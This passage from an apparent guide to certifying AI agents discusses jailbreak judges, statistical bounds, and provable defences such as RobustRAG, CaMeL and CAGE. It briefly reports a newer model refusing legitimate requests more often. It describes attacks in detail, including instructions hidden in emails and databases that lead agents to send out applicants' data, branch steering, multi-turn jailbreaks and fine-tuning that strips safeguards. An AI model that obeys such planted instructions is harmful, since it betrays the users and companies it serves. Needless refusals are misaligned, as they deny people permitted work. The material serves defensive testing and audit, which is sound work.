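False alarms add up when a tester makes many tries and counts a task as lost after a single flagged reply. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a judge has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after correction for these false alarms. Its remedy is to collect several flagged replies for each task instead of stopping at the first.

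The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged forbidden requests many times. The success rate was 100% when they only checked the replies for refusal phrases, 50% when they used a stricter model judge, and 42% when people informally reviewed the replies.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) finds that a specialised classifier used as a judge flags too many replies as successful attacks, whereas general language models miss too many. A model judge can miss harmful content when the reply opens with a refusal. The same adjustment can't correct for both false alarms and missed attacks, so a certifier has to report the error rates of the judge it used.

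When a record shows no successful attacks, missed attacks are a greater worry than false alarms. If the judge misses 14.8% of successes, the upper bound on the attack success rate for 5,835 tests rises only from 0.051% to 0.060%. If it misses half, the bound doubles. Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be expected to produce about six false alarms in 5,835 tests. A record with none would therefore suggest that the judge had a very high threshold for flagging attacks, that it used a mechanical check, or that people had reviewed its verdicts, and a buyer should ask which explanation applies.

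For a goal such as a refund, checking the ledger avoids most of these errors. Anthropic switched to this kind of check in its browser tests. In 2025 it used a language model as judge, and said the judge might raise false alarms but missed almost nothing. In the 2026 test, a program in each simulated environment checked whether the attack had worked.

### Tests are not a sample of future attacks

The 3/n bound applies only to further tests from the same source, such as another batch of messages by the same team using the same methods. It doesn't cover the attacks that criminals will try next year, because a tester can't sample those at random the way a pollster samples voters.

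The mix of tests can greatly change a model's overall failure rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. If 95% of the tests were direct, the overall failure rate would be about 0.24%. With an even split, it would be about 1.9%. The model would be equally secure in both cases, and an attacker who knew these figures would use only indirect attacks.

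The result also depends on how strong the attacks are. In the coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models, so the 0.56% rate doesn't show what an attacker tuned to Opus 5 could do. But the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 tries at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know the target less well, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The rate in actual use could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one.

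If no attacks succeed, the attacks may have been too weak. In November 2025, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the computer-use test when the model used extended thinking, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark" and that stronger attacks were needed. Adaptive attacks on published defences have also shown that earlier tests were too weak. Certifiers should conclude that they need stronger attacks when client after client gets a perfect score.

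#### Forecasting rare failures

Even if future attacks resemble the tests, a small test can miss failures that appear after a hundred times as many messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. They estimate the probability that each message would succeed if sent again, rather than recording only whether it succeeded, and then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of messages increases.

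Suppose the supplier's tester writes 1,000 hostile emails. The best 1% of them work at least 0.1% of the time, and the best 0.1% work at least 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again each time the number of emails grows tenfold:

| Emails written | Logarithm of the best email's success probability | Success probability |
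|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.0 | 13% |

If the tester had sent each of the 1,000 emails just once, quite possibly none would have worked. The forecast is that someone who wrote 100,000 similar emails would probably find one that works about one in every eight times it is sent.

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities rather than to two points. They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Its forecasts of the highest success probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report 86% when using 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate,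 since a forecast of 1% could mean anything between 0.1% and 10%. But such a forecast is still more informative than a record of no failures.

The method assumes that future messages come from the same source as the tests and that attackers don't adapt to the agent. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, and a forecast based on ten messages can change a lot if the tester writes a different set. For most of their experiments, the researchers could calculate small probabilities directly from the model's numerical outputs, but a tester with access only to the supplier's chat window would have to send each email thousands of times to estimate them.

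Extra testing cannot entirely remove the problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that inspected behaviour alone cannot bound what an adversary does after the inspection.

### What to publish instead of a pass

A certifier can't say how often an agent will fail against every future attacker, but it can say how hard the testers tried, what they found and how uncertain the results are. Suppose it tested the electricity supplier's agent on 60 tasks for each of three kinds of attack. It could publish a table like this invented one:

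| Attack | Techniques | Tries per task | Successful tries | Tasks lost | 95% interval for tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection through chat | 22 | 100 | 0 of 6,000 | 0 of 60 | 0–6.0% |
| Instruction hidden in an email | 17 | 100 | 31 of 6,000 | 3 of 60 | 1.0–13.9% |
| False identity on the phone | 9 | 10 | 40 of 600 | 12 of 60 | 10.8–32.3% |

The agent resisted 99.4% of the testers' 12,600 tries, but impostors on the phone succeeded on a fifth of the tasks. They had only ten tries per task, so more calls would probably have raised that share.

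The intervals treat each task as one observation because tries at the same task are closely related. For zero failures in 60 tasks, the upper limit is 6.0%, slightly above the 5% that 3/n gives, because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions. If the tasks were very similar to each other, the true uncertainty would be greater.

The certifier should also report the testing effort behind the table, including the testers' working hours, their knowledge of the agent, the automated attacker's computing time and the stopping rule. The intervals don't reflect any of this, because they depend only on the number of tasks and how many the agent lost.

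For each kind of attack, readers also need to know how often the most successful attack worked. Suppose the 31 successful emails in the table include one message that obtained a refund in 24 of 100 attempts. An attacker who discovered it would keep sending it, so the 24% success rate is more urgent for the supplier than the 0.5% average. The certifier can publish the success rate and a general description of the message, and give the exact text only to the supplier.

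Anthropic's tables for Opus 5 already contain much of this. They give the number of tries and the success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. They don't include intervals, but Anthropic warns that a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts is "not distinguishable from noise". Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask vendors for the number of distinct techniques, the results against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still completes its work.

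A certifier could also report the judge's error rates and how many verdicts people checked. None of this needs many more tests than AIUC already runs. With 5,835 tests, a certifier could try each of 583 attack tasks ten times, and a buyer could see which ones the agent failed to resist.

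## Guarantees that can be proved, and what they assume

Even if 6,000 emails with hidden instructions fail to get a refund from the electricity supplier's agent, the next one may still succeed. A proof can rule this out for every email within a stated limit, including emails nobody has written yet. The proof's value to a buyer depends largely on whether real attackers have to stay within that limit.

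### Small changes to an input

Randomized smoothing, a well-known method of this kind, comes from image recognition. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change by an attacker shifts these results only slightly, so a clear winner stays the winner. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

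R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share that get any other answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full range of brightness, or each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of that range.

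The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works, but the noise makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and provably right on 49% against changes of up to 0.5. At a limit of 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. Cohen and colleagues had to estimate the shares by sampling, so each guarantee holds only with high probability.

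Limiting the size of a change works poorly for text. Deleting "not" from a message changes one word but reverses the meaning, so the agent should respond differently. A stranger who emails the supplier can also write an entirely new message instead of altering an existing one. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) say in *CAGE* that smoothing a classifier of language-model transcripts is infeasible because text is high-dimensional, discrete and unstable in meaning.

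Limiting the size of a change makes more sense for speech than for text because sound is continuous. Such a limit might cover a faint alteration to a voicemail. But it may not cover a room echo, which can change a recording a great deal while still sounding natural, or a caller who says something else.

### Voting over retrieved passages

For an agent that searches documents, a proof can assume a limit on how many passages an attacker controls but no limit on what they say. Suppose retrieval fetches ten passages and the model answers the question from each one separately, giving seven votes for A and three for B. An attacker who rewrites one passage can at most change the vote to six against four, so A still wins whatever the passage says. Rewriting two passages can force a tie at five each, so the guarantee covers only one corrupted passage.

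Real answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG, the method that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, handles this in four steps:

1. The software divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. The model answers the question from each group without seeing the others.
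3. The software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that enough answers share.
4. The model writes the final answer from these keywords alone, without the passages.

A single corrupted passage can add at most one vote to any keyword. Suppose a keyword needs three votes to survive. Keywords with three or more votes from uncorrupted passages always survive, and those with fewer than two never do, so the attacker can influence only those with exactly two. The method runs the model on every combination of these borderline keywords. If even the worst final answer is correct, the question is provably safe. If there are too many combinations to check, the question is counted as unproven.

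With RobustRAG, the small open model Mistral-7B correctly answered 71% of 100 questions about recent news when none of the ten retrieved passages was corrupted. For 38% of the questions, its answer is proved to be correct even if an attacker corrupts one passage. Without RobustRAG, the model answered 69% correctly and had no guarantee. Two tested attacks cut that accuracy to 5% and 16%, but accuracy with RobustRAG was 72% under both. RobustRAG's accuracy under the worst possible attack on one passage is therefore between 38% and 72%.

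How much RobustRAG reduces answer quality depends on the task and on how the software combines the answers. A second version, which combines the model's word-by-word predictions instead of keywords, lost seven percentage points on the same questions. For short biographies, the average score given by a model judge fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 71.2 with this version and 64.8 with the keyword version. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer.

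The 38% figure is for these questions and this model. Xiang and colleagues needed the correct answers and a set of uncorrupted passages to calculate it. The supplier has neither when a customer asks something new.

The guarantee also assumes that honest, useful passages outnumber corrupted ones. This is plausible for web search, where an attacker would struggle to control most of the top results. It is much less plausible for the supplier's mailbox, because a stranger can send six emails as easily as one. RobustRAG could guarantee nothing when five of the ten passages were corrupt. A vote also doesn't help when only one email contains the answer, such as a customer's latest meter reading.

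*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible subset of a given size from the retrieved passages and represents each subset by its embeddings. It chooses the subset at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all the subsets, and averages that subset's embeddings. This works only if most subsets contain no poisoned passage. For example, ten passages give 45 subsets of two. If two passages are poisoned, 28 subsets are clean, which is still a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are clean.

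The proof limits how far poisoned passages can move the chosen embedding. It doesn't establish that the answer is correct, since two passages can have similar embeddings but opposite meanings. Tan and colleagues say they don't need honest and poisoned passages to be strictly separated in the embedding space, but they later assume separability to argue that the centre stays with the honest ones. In their test on a collection of web search questions, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. The proof doesn't guarantee either of these measured rates. The method is designed to counter false statements, not hidden instructions.

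### Limiting what a fooled model can do

These proofs concern what a model will answer. A guarantee about the system instead assumes that an attacker may fool the model, and limits what happens next. For example, the $100 cap in the refund tool's code holds whichever model the agent uses.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea to everything an agent does. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request, but never the content of emails or documents, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools, and labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function)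 checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a customer asks the supplier's agent to check the meter reading she emailed and refund any overpayment. The plan might be to fetch her email, extract the reading, compare it with her bill and, if she has overpaid, refund her account. An instruction in the email to credit a different account can't add a step to this plan, because the model that wrote the plan never receives the email.

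The email can still change the number that the quarantined model extracts. A false number could make the bill look too high and trigger the refund step already in the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee on the plan does not rule it out. A policy that accepts only amounts from the supplier's own ledger could prevent the wrongful refund.

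CaMeL also trusts the person who makes the request. This suits a personal assistant, which should protect its user, but the supplier also has to protect itself from its customers. Although CaMeL alone would protect an honest customer from a stranger's email, a dishonest customer could still deceive the supplier's agent with a false story, because the privileged model makes its plan from the customer's request. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, gives values from the user their own label. The supplier could then write a policy that never lets an account number typed by a customer determine where a refund goes.

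CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, an older idea in computer security in which data is labeled by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Anything computed from the data inherits its labels. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks these labels while the agent runs. It enforces what the paper calls explicit secrecy and integrity. These cover data that goes into a tool call, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of steps.

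#### The cost in completed tasks

Published figures for CaMeL's cost vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises its performance on the AgentDojo benchmark as comparable to that of other agents. Later runs by other researchers were much less favourable:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). SecureClaw itself, a rival design, completed 59.
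- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its data policies switched on. The paper's own agent, whose controls are always on, completed roughly twice as many.

Both papers promote competing systems, and the adaptation may have made CaMeL fail some tasks. But other tasks fail because no secure policy can allow them. For example, if a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests, the email would determine what the agent does. *The LLMbda Calculus* makes some of these tasks possible by letting a program explicitly approve a blocked flow, which somewhat weakens security.

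CaMeL's planner also has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. This seems to be less of a problem for better models. On another benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without data policies cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

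Designs also differ in how much computation they need. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step.

#### Secure agents that fail together

A guarantee that holds for each agent alone may not hold when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to an employee over Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

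The multi-CaMeL paper proves that this kind of failure is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results on freely. To prevent it, multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

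GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness, since stronger attacks might succeed. Multi-CaMeL's zero success rate is better supported, because its interpreter blocks the route that the attacks used. A buyer who sees only the attack success rate can't distinguish between the two results.

### Proofs for payments and tool results

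CaMeL checks where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee correctness by comparing independent sources. Their main example is a payment with a payee, an amount and an account.

One theorem applies when an attacker controls at most k sources. Under it, a system can safely make a payment only if exactly one version of the payment fits the evidence, given that limit. If two versions fit, the documents would look the same whichever was true, so a system that never pays wrongly must refuse and refer the payment to a person.

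When N independent sources all agree, this condition becomes N > 2k. Tolerating one corrupt source requires three sources in all, tolerating two requires five, and tolerating three requires seven. If there are only two sources and one is corrupt, the system can detect a disagreement and stop, but it can't determine which source is right.

Copies of an entry aren't independent sources. If a national sanctions list repeats a United Nations entry, an attacker who corrupts the UN entry corrupts both. Pandey and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest number of organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence.

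The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge the origin of a record.
- Certain reference lists, such as approved bank accounts, are correct.
- A trusted identifier ties each record to the right transaction.
- The software extracts values correctly from honest sources.

The last of these is the hardest to guarantee, because the same model usually reads every source. If it misreads them all in the same way, the sources will appear to agree.

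Independent evidence is also scarce. Of 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, only about 15% had entries from three or more apparently independent authorities, and roughly three-quarters depended on one. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three separate confirmations of where their code came from, but two of the three always traced back to GitHub, so no package had more than two independent confirmations.

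The method worked well when there were enough sources. The researchers put a deceptive instruction in one of five documents and tested five models. Four followed it every time, and an agent that relied on those models made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. The proposed check allowed no wrong payments and held up at most 4% of honest ones. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the models. AgentDojo would be a poor test of the method because it provides only one source for each fact, so the check would refuse every time.

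For the supplier's agent, the amount of a refund is easier to protect than the account it is sent to. The ledger limits what the customer can be owed, but the only source for a new bank account may be the customer's own message. No vote can confirm that account, so the supplier needs a trusted reference, such as the account the customer paid the bill from.

Delattre and colleagues address a different problem, in which a tool returns a valid record that is slightly wrong or out of date. In their example, an agent is about to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record is labelled as a credit check, for which the highest acceptable score is 0.60, but the score might really come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is 0.52. The true score might also be up to 0.10 higher.

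| Possible error | Worst score | Limit | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Wrong label only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

The paper that introduces CAGE proves that separate guarantees for labels and numbers don't add up to a guarantee for both together. CAGE goes through every label the record could plausibly have, tests the worst possible score for each, and allows the action only if all of them pass.

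If the rules exist as suitable code, CAGE can check them directly in less than a microsecond. On realistic data, this version allowed 57% of card transactions and 46% of decisions based on server measurements, and sent the rest for review. If the rules exist only as past decisions, a model has to learn them, and the proof then applies to the learned model. In one test of this version, the proof was valid for the learned model, but 8.2% of the actions it allowed would have broken the actual rules under at least one combination of errors that CAGE is meant to cover.

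The guarantee also fails if the data is older than CAGE assumes. For card transactions, scores drifted beyond the permitted 0.10 after about ten seconds. The share of decisions the whole system wrongly allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1% as Delattre and colleagues let it use older data. They state that CAGE does not certify resistance to prompt injection.

### What the proofs leave out

A planted falsehood, such as a wrong number for the supplier's refund hotline, contains no instruction for these systems to block. A CaMeL agent can follow its plan exactly and still pass that number on to a customer. Voting helps only if enough untampered passages contain the right number.

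The labels can also be wrong. A proof that untrusted text can't determine who receives a refund depends on a list of trusted sources written by the supplier. If that list includes the help centre, the software will also treat any customer comments that later appear there as trusted.

An agent can keep all its guarantees and still carry out a request that a user was tricked into making. For example, a fraudster might phone a customer, pose as the supplier and persuade her to change the account that receives her refunds. The agent's guarantees allow the change because her request is authentic.

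Finally, the enforcing code can contain mistakes. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate meant to check where an agent sends data. It inspected fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate did not check them. Three attacks succeeded in 576 test cases, all through a tool that changes passwords rather than through the unchecked email fields.

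Agents that work through a screen can also be misled by false content on it, even when their plan is sound. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a fake cookie banner and an attack that altered pixels both got past extra checks on what the agent saw.

### Checking a guarantee by reading the code

An auditor can check much of a system guarantee without sending the agent a single hostile message. The work is closer to reviewing a payment system than to red-teaming:

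| Guarantee | What the auditor examines | A fault to look for | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 | The refund tool's code, and every other route to the payment system | A second tool that issues credits without a cap | Nothing |
| Emails can't add steps to a plan | Everything that reaches the planning model | A tool's error message that quotes the email | Whether the plan does what the customer asked |
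| Untrusted data can't choose the recipient | The labels, and the policy for each tool | A field that the policy doesn't check, such as "bcc" | Nothing, if labels and policy are correct |
| One corrupt passage can't change the answer | How the software groups passages and counts votes | One stranger who supplies several passages | How large the majority is for each question |
| One corrupt source can't redirect a payment | Who controls each source | Two records copied from the same place | Whether it extracts honest values correctly |

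The auditor's most important task is to establish that every tool call passes through the enforcing code. Even a perfect policy can't protect the refund tool if an engineer has left open an older connection that bypasses that code. The auditor can then compare each tool's full list of fields with the fields the policy checks. That comparison would have exposed the gap in *The Same Zero*.

Software can do some of this checking. CaMeLoT converts a plan into a map of every step the agent could take, then checks the map against rules before the agent calls any tool. For example, a rule can forbid payments whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the steps that lead to the violation, and the planning model can try again. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately include loop paths that may never occur in practice, so the checker may reject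 some safe plans. An auditor would still need to review the rules and the program that builds the map.

The supplier's testers can also replace the model with a script that makes every kind of forbidden request, such as a refund of $101, a stranger's record or an email with a hidden "bcc". The enforcing code should refuse them all. This test is harsher than trying to make a real model misbehave, because the script always makes the forbidden request and can try every tool and field in a few minutes.

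## Whether results hold after a model, prompt or document changes

The electricity supplier's refund tool should refuse a script's forbidden requests whichever model the agent uses. Most of the other results behind a certificate depend on the model, and models change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. A company with quarterly outside tests in mid-July and mid-October could have adopted Opus 5 and replaced it between the two.

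### What each change can invalidate

The table assumes that the supplier changes one component and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Results it can invalidate | Results that should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | All attack tests in which the model makes a choice, and the rate of wrongful refusals | Limits in code, such as the $100 cap |
| System prompt | The same as for a new model | Limits in code |
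| Filters | Attacks that the old filter stopped, and honest messages that it let through | Attacks that testers ran with the filter off |
| Documents or retriever | Hidden instructions, planted falsehoods, access rights | Most attacks through the conversation |
| Tools and permissions | Tool-call tests, and estimates of the harm from a successful attack | Tests of what the agent says without using a tool |
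| Speech components | Everything that testers tried by phone | Tests through the chat window |

A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Many models can reason at length before they answer, called thinking, and a company may switch this off to save time and money. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 without added safeguards, switching it off raised the success rate of hidden instructions from 7.03% to 17.44% of attempts when the model was writing code, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% when the model was using a web browser. A tester therefore has to record the setting along with the model's name.

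Editing the system prompt can have just as large an effect. In *SEA*, the social engineering benchmark, adding one safety prompt almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4. An engineer who deleted a passage like that to shorten the prompt might undo the whole improvement.

Limits on conversation length need the same care. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations. If the supplier's agent ended every chat after three messages when testers attacked it, and the supplier later removed that limit, the old result would be weak evidence about longer chats.

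Documents change every day, so repeating the attack tests after each edit is impractical, and the supplier needs a rule for deciding which edits require a retest. The results should still hold after someone corrects the opening hours in a help article. However, adding that the agent may accept a meter number as proof of identity changes the identity check, and an impostor may now pass it with the number from a discarded bill. Deleting articles can also help an attacker, because the agent is more likely to retrieve a planted email on a topic that few genuine documents cover.

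A change in permissions can raise the risk without changing the attack success rate. If the supplier raises the refund cap from $100 to $500, the same attack can cost it five times as much. Tools that other companies run can also change without any action by the supplier's engineers. Many agents reach such tools through MCP servers, programs that describe their functions to the model in text, so anyone who rewrites a description changes the model's input. Under B006, AIUC suggests monitoring these descriptions for unauthorised changes, but only as an optional control.

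Engineers often change several things at once, for example by rewriting the prompt to suit a new model. The tester then has to attack the combination that will go live. Also testing the new model with the old prompt would help show whether the model or the prompt caused any rise in successful attacks.

### Changes by the certificate holder and by the model provider

The supplier's engineers decide when to change a prompt, a filter or a tool, so they can test the change first. They can also test a new model before switching to it if the agent requests a fixed version from the model's provider. If the agent instead requests a moving alias, a general name such as one ending in "latest", the provider can redirect it to a newer model whenever it chooses, and the engineers may not get to test that model first. Providers eventually retire old models, and every agent still using a retired version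 then has to switch.

Requests sent to one model name may also be answered by more than one model. Anthropic tested a setup in which safety classifiers pass some requests for Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic believes this is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable, although the combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of alignment. Opus 4.8 is also much more vulnerable to prompt injection. In the coding test, hidden instructions succeeded against it about 13 times as often as against Opus 5. A tester should therefore find out which model answered each attack, as well as which one the agent requested.

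If the supplier buys its agent from a software vendor, it may learn of a new model only from the vendor's release notes. Acquia (2026), which sells software for building websites, announced one on 3 March in a single line: "The AI model has been updated to Claude Sonnet 4.5." According to Veeva's *Vault AI Releases* (2026), the company's AI releases may include model updates, and customers are told about them on the day of release. Neither page mentions a certificate, but a certified vendor that worked the same way would give its customers no time to test the new model before it started answering their callers.

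The supplier can use its contract to ask for notice of changes. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that evidence on a high-risk system may include the provider's obligation to give such notice, but the vendor checks in AIUC-1 (E006), which cover matters such as data handling, security and legal compliance, do not list this obligation. Zeltser advises buyers to identify which model versions the audit covered, and warns that if the scope is described only as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

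A supplier whose agent uses an alias can also watch for unannounced changes, for example by sending the same 50 test messages every day and looking for a sudden shift in the answers. Fifty messages are too few to measure robustness, but a shift could show that a proper retest is due.

### Robustness across successive models

Newer models are often, but not always, harder to attack than the ones they replace, and the difference depends on the kind of attack. The table gives results from the Opus 5 system card for attacks that use hidden instructions, with thinking on and no added safeguards. The first three rows give the share of attempts that succeeded. The last row gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on a Gray Swan benchmark.

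| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Using a web browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in all four tests. But Anthropic reported in its system card for Opus 4.8 that the model was "somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7" in several settings where it acts as an agent, including in its resistance to prompt injection, although it was better at refusing malicious requests. A company that upgraded to Opus 4.8 for its better refusals would have had to test whether its agents had become less robust.

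Anthropic held that safeguards could make up the difference. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it isn't clear they do, because they are a patch applied at deployment. This objection matters for a supplier that builds its own agent, because the agent may not have the safeguards that Anthropic tested.

A move from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 would be even harder to judge from one test. The agent would look about as robust as before when writing code and more robust when operating a computer, but the attack success rate in the browser test would rise from 0.93% to 29.7%. With auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards in Anthropic's own products, no browser attack succeeded against either model. A tester who tried only the complete system would therefore not notice that the new model had made the agent far more dependent on its safeguards.

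The sizes of these improvements are uncertain. The automated attacker in the coding test had trained against earlier models, which Anthropic does not name. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, part of the gap between it and Opus 5 comes from the attacker's practice against Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Gray Swan benchmark, because the attacks came from a contest whose participants had been attacking that model. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported on bug bounties in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when its card came out.

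Results from different years are even harder to compare. The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported come from an earlier benchmark, so they shouldn't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5. That figure comes from a newer test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the newer benchmark replaced one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score.

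Attack success rates changed less between versions of OpenAI's models. On the newer benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of GPT-5.6 variant made a much larger difference, with rates of 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A supplier could switch from Sol to Luna and still truthfully tell its certifier that the agent ran on GPT-5.6.

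Updates can also change how an agent treats honest customers. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests for help with cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused legitimate requests more often. Sonnet 5 was better on most measures of alignment and slightly worse on others. For example, it was slightly more likely to follow a harmful system prompt.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions. With a well-known jailbreak added, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered fewer questions in June than in March, and GPT-3.5 answered more. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still a good example of why a tester should name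 the exact version tested.

#### Fine-tuning

A company can also change a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on the company's own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests with ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Harmless training data also weakened the models' safeguards, though by less. The experiments tested harmful requests, not prompt injection, and training on examples of injection can make a model more resistant to it. Even so, a supplier that fine-tunes its model on old customer conversations only to improve the model's tone should repeat the attack tests.

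#### Retests of certified agents

No certificate holder appears to have published a comparison of its agent before and after a model update. *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal*, by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, is typical of the announcements. It reports more than 3,000 tests across 73 categories of attack with "zero critical failures", which does not rule out failures that the testers rated as less than critical. Harvey promises further technical tests at least every quarter, but the figures describe only the agent that earned the certificate. Fin explains that the quarterly tests are necessary to keep the certificate valid, so a buyer can infer from a valid certificate that the tests took place, but not whether the newest model did better or worse.

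### Rules for changed products

Certification schemes had to deal with changing products long before anyone certified an AI agent. The table compares two of these older approaches with AIUC-1 and AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board.

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The calendar, plus changes that the vendor has listed in advance | Outside attack tests every quarter and all controls every year; the vendor's own tests before a listed change |
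| AIUC's advice to the Board | A material change | The risks, controls and tests that the change affects |
| Common Criteria assurance continuity | A change that the certifier considers major | The changed parts, with earlier results for the rest |
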